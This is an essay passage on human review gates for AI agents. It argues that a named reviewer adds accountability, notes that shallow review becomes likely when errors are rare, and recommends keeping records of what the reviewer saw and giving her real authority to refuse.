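A review gate can be useful even when it catches few errors, because it makes a particular person answerable for the decision. A customer whose refund was refused can ask that person to explain or reconsider. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends using automated monitoring to choose which cases need attention and having a named person decide them.

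EU law already gives some weight to this kind of responsibility. As Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026) explains, publishers must normally label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, but not if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The exemption does not depend on how many errors the reviewer finds.

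But holding reviewers responsible does little if they have no real chance to notice a mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that when errors are rare and their consequences seem remote, shallow review becomes rational even for a careful person. Yu and colleagues found that reviewers approved more as they gained experience, which may be an example. A company that gives someone 2,000 approvals a day and blames her for the one that goes wrong is making her a scapegoat without making its agent any safer.

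Safer designs can also reduce the reviewer's responsibility. *Don't blame me* (2026) gives the example of a person supervising delivery drones. Preventing her from choosing dangerous options makes a crash less likely, but it also gives her less control over the outcome and so less responsibility for it. If the company added human oversight so that someone would be responsible, the safety measure partly defeats that purpose. Keeping the reviewer responsible is still a poor reason to leave a dangerous option available. The company can instead hold the manager who decides the agent's permissions responsible for them.

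The net cost of having a person answer for an agent's actions varies greatly. Reviewing a $250 refund costs $2 and saves $1.50, and a company could reasonably pay the 50-cent difference when customers care who made the decision. Reviewing every draft edit would cost about $686,000 a year more than it saves. A named editor who answers for the finished documents would provide most of the same accountability for far less.

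If the company keeps a gate for this reason, it should be able to show what the reviewer saw. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* distinguishes a record that somebody approved a decision from evidence of what she saw and whether she could have intervened. For a refund, that means keeping the customer's message and the order history as they appeared on the approval screen, and the reviewer's reason for her decision. It also means giving her the authority to refuse and enough time to use it.
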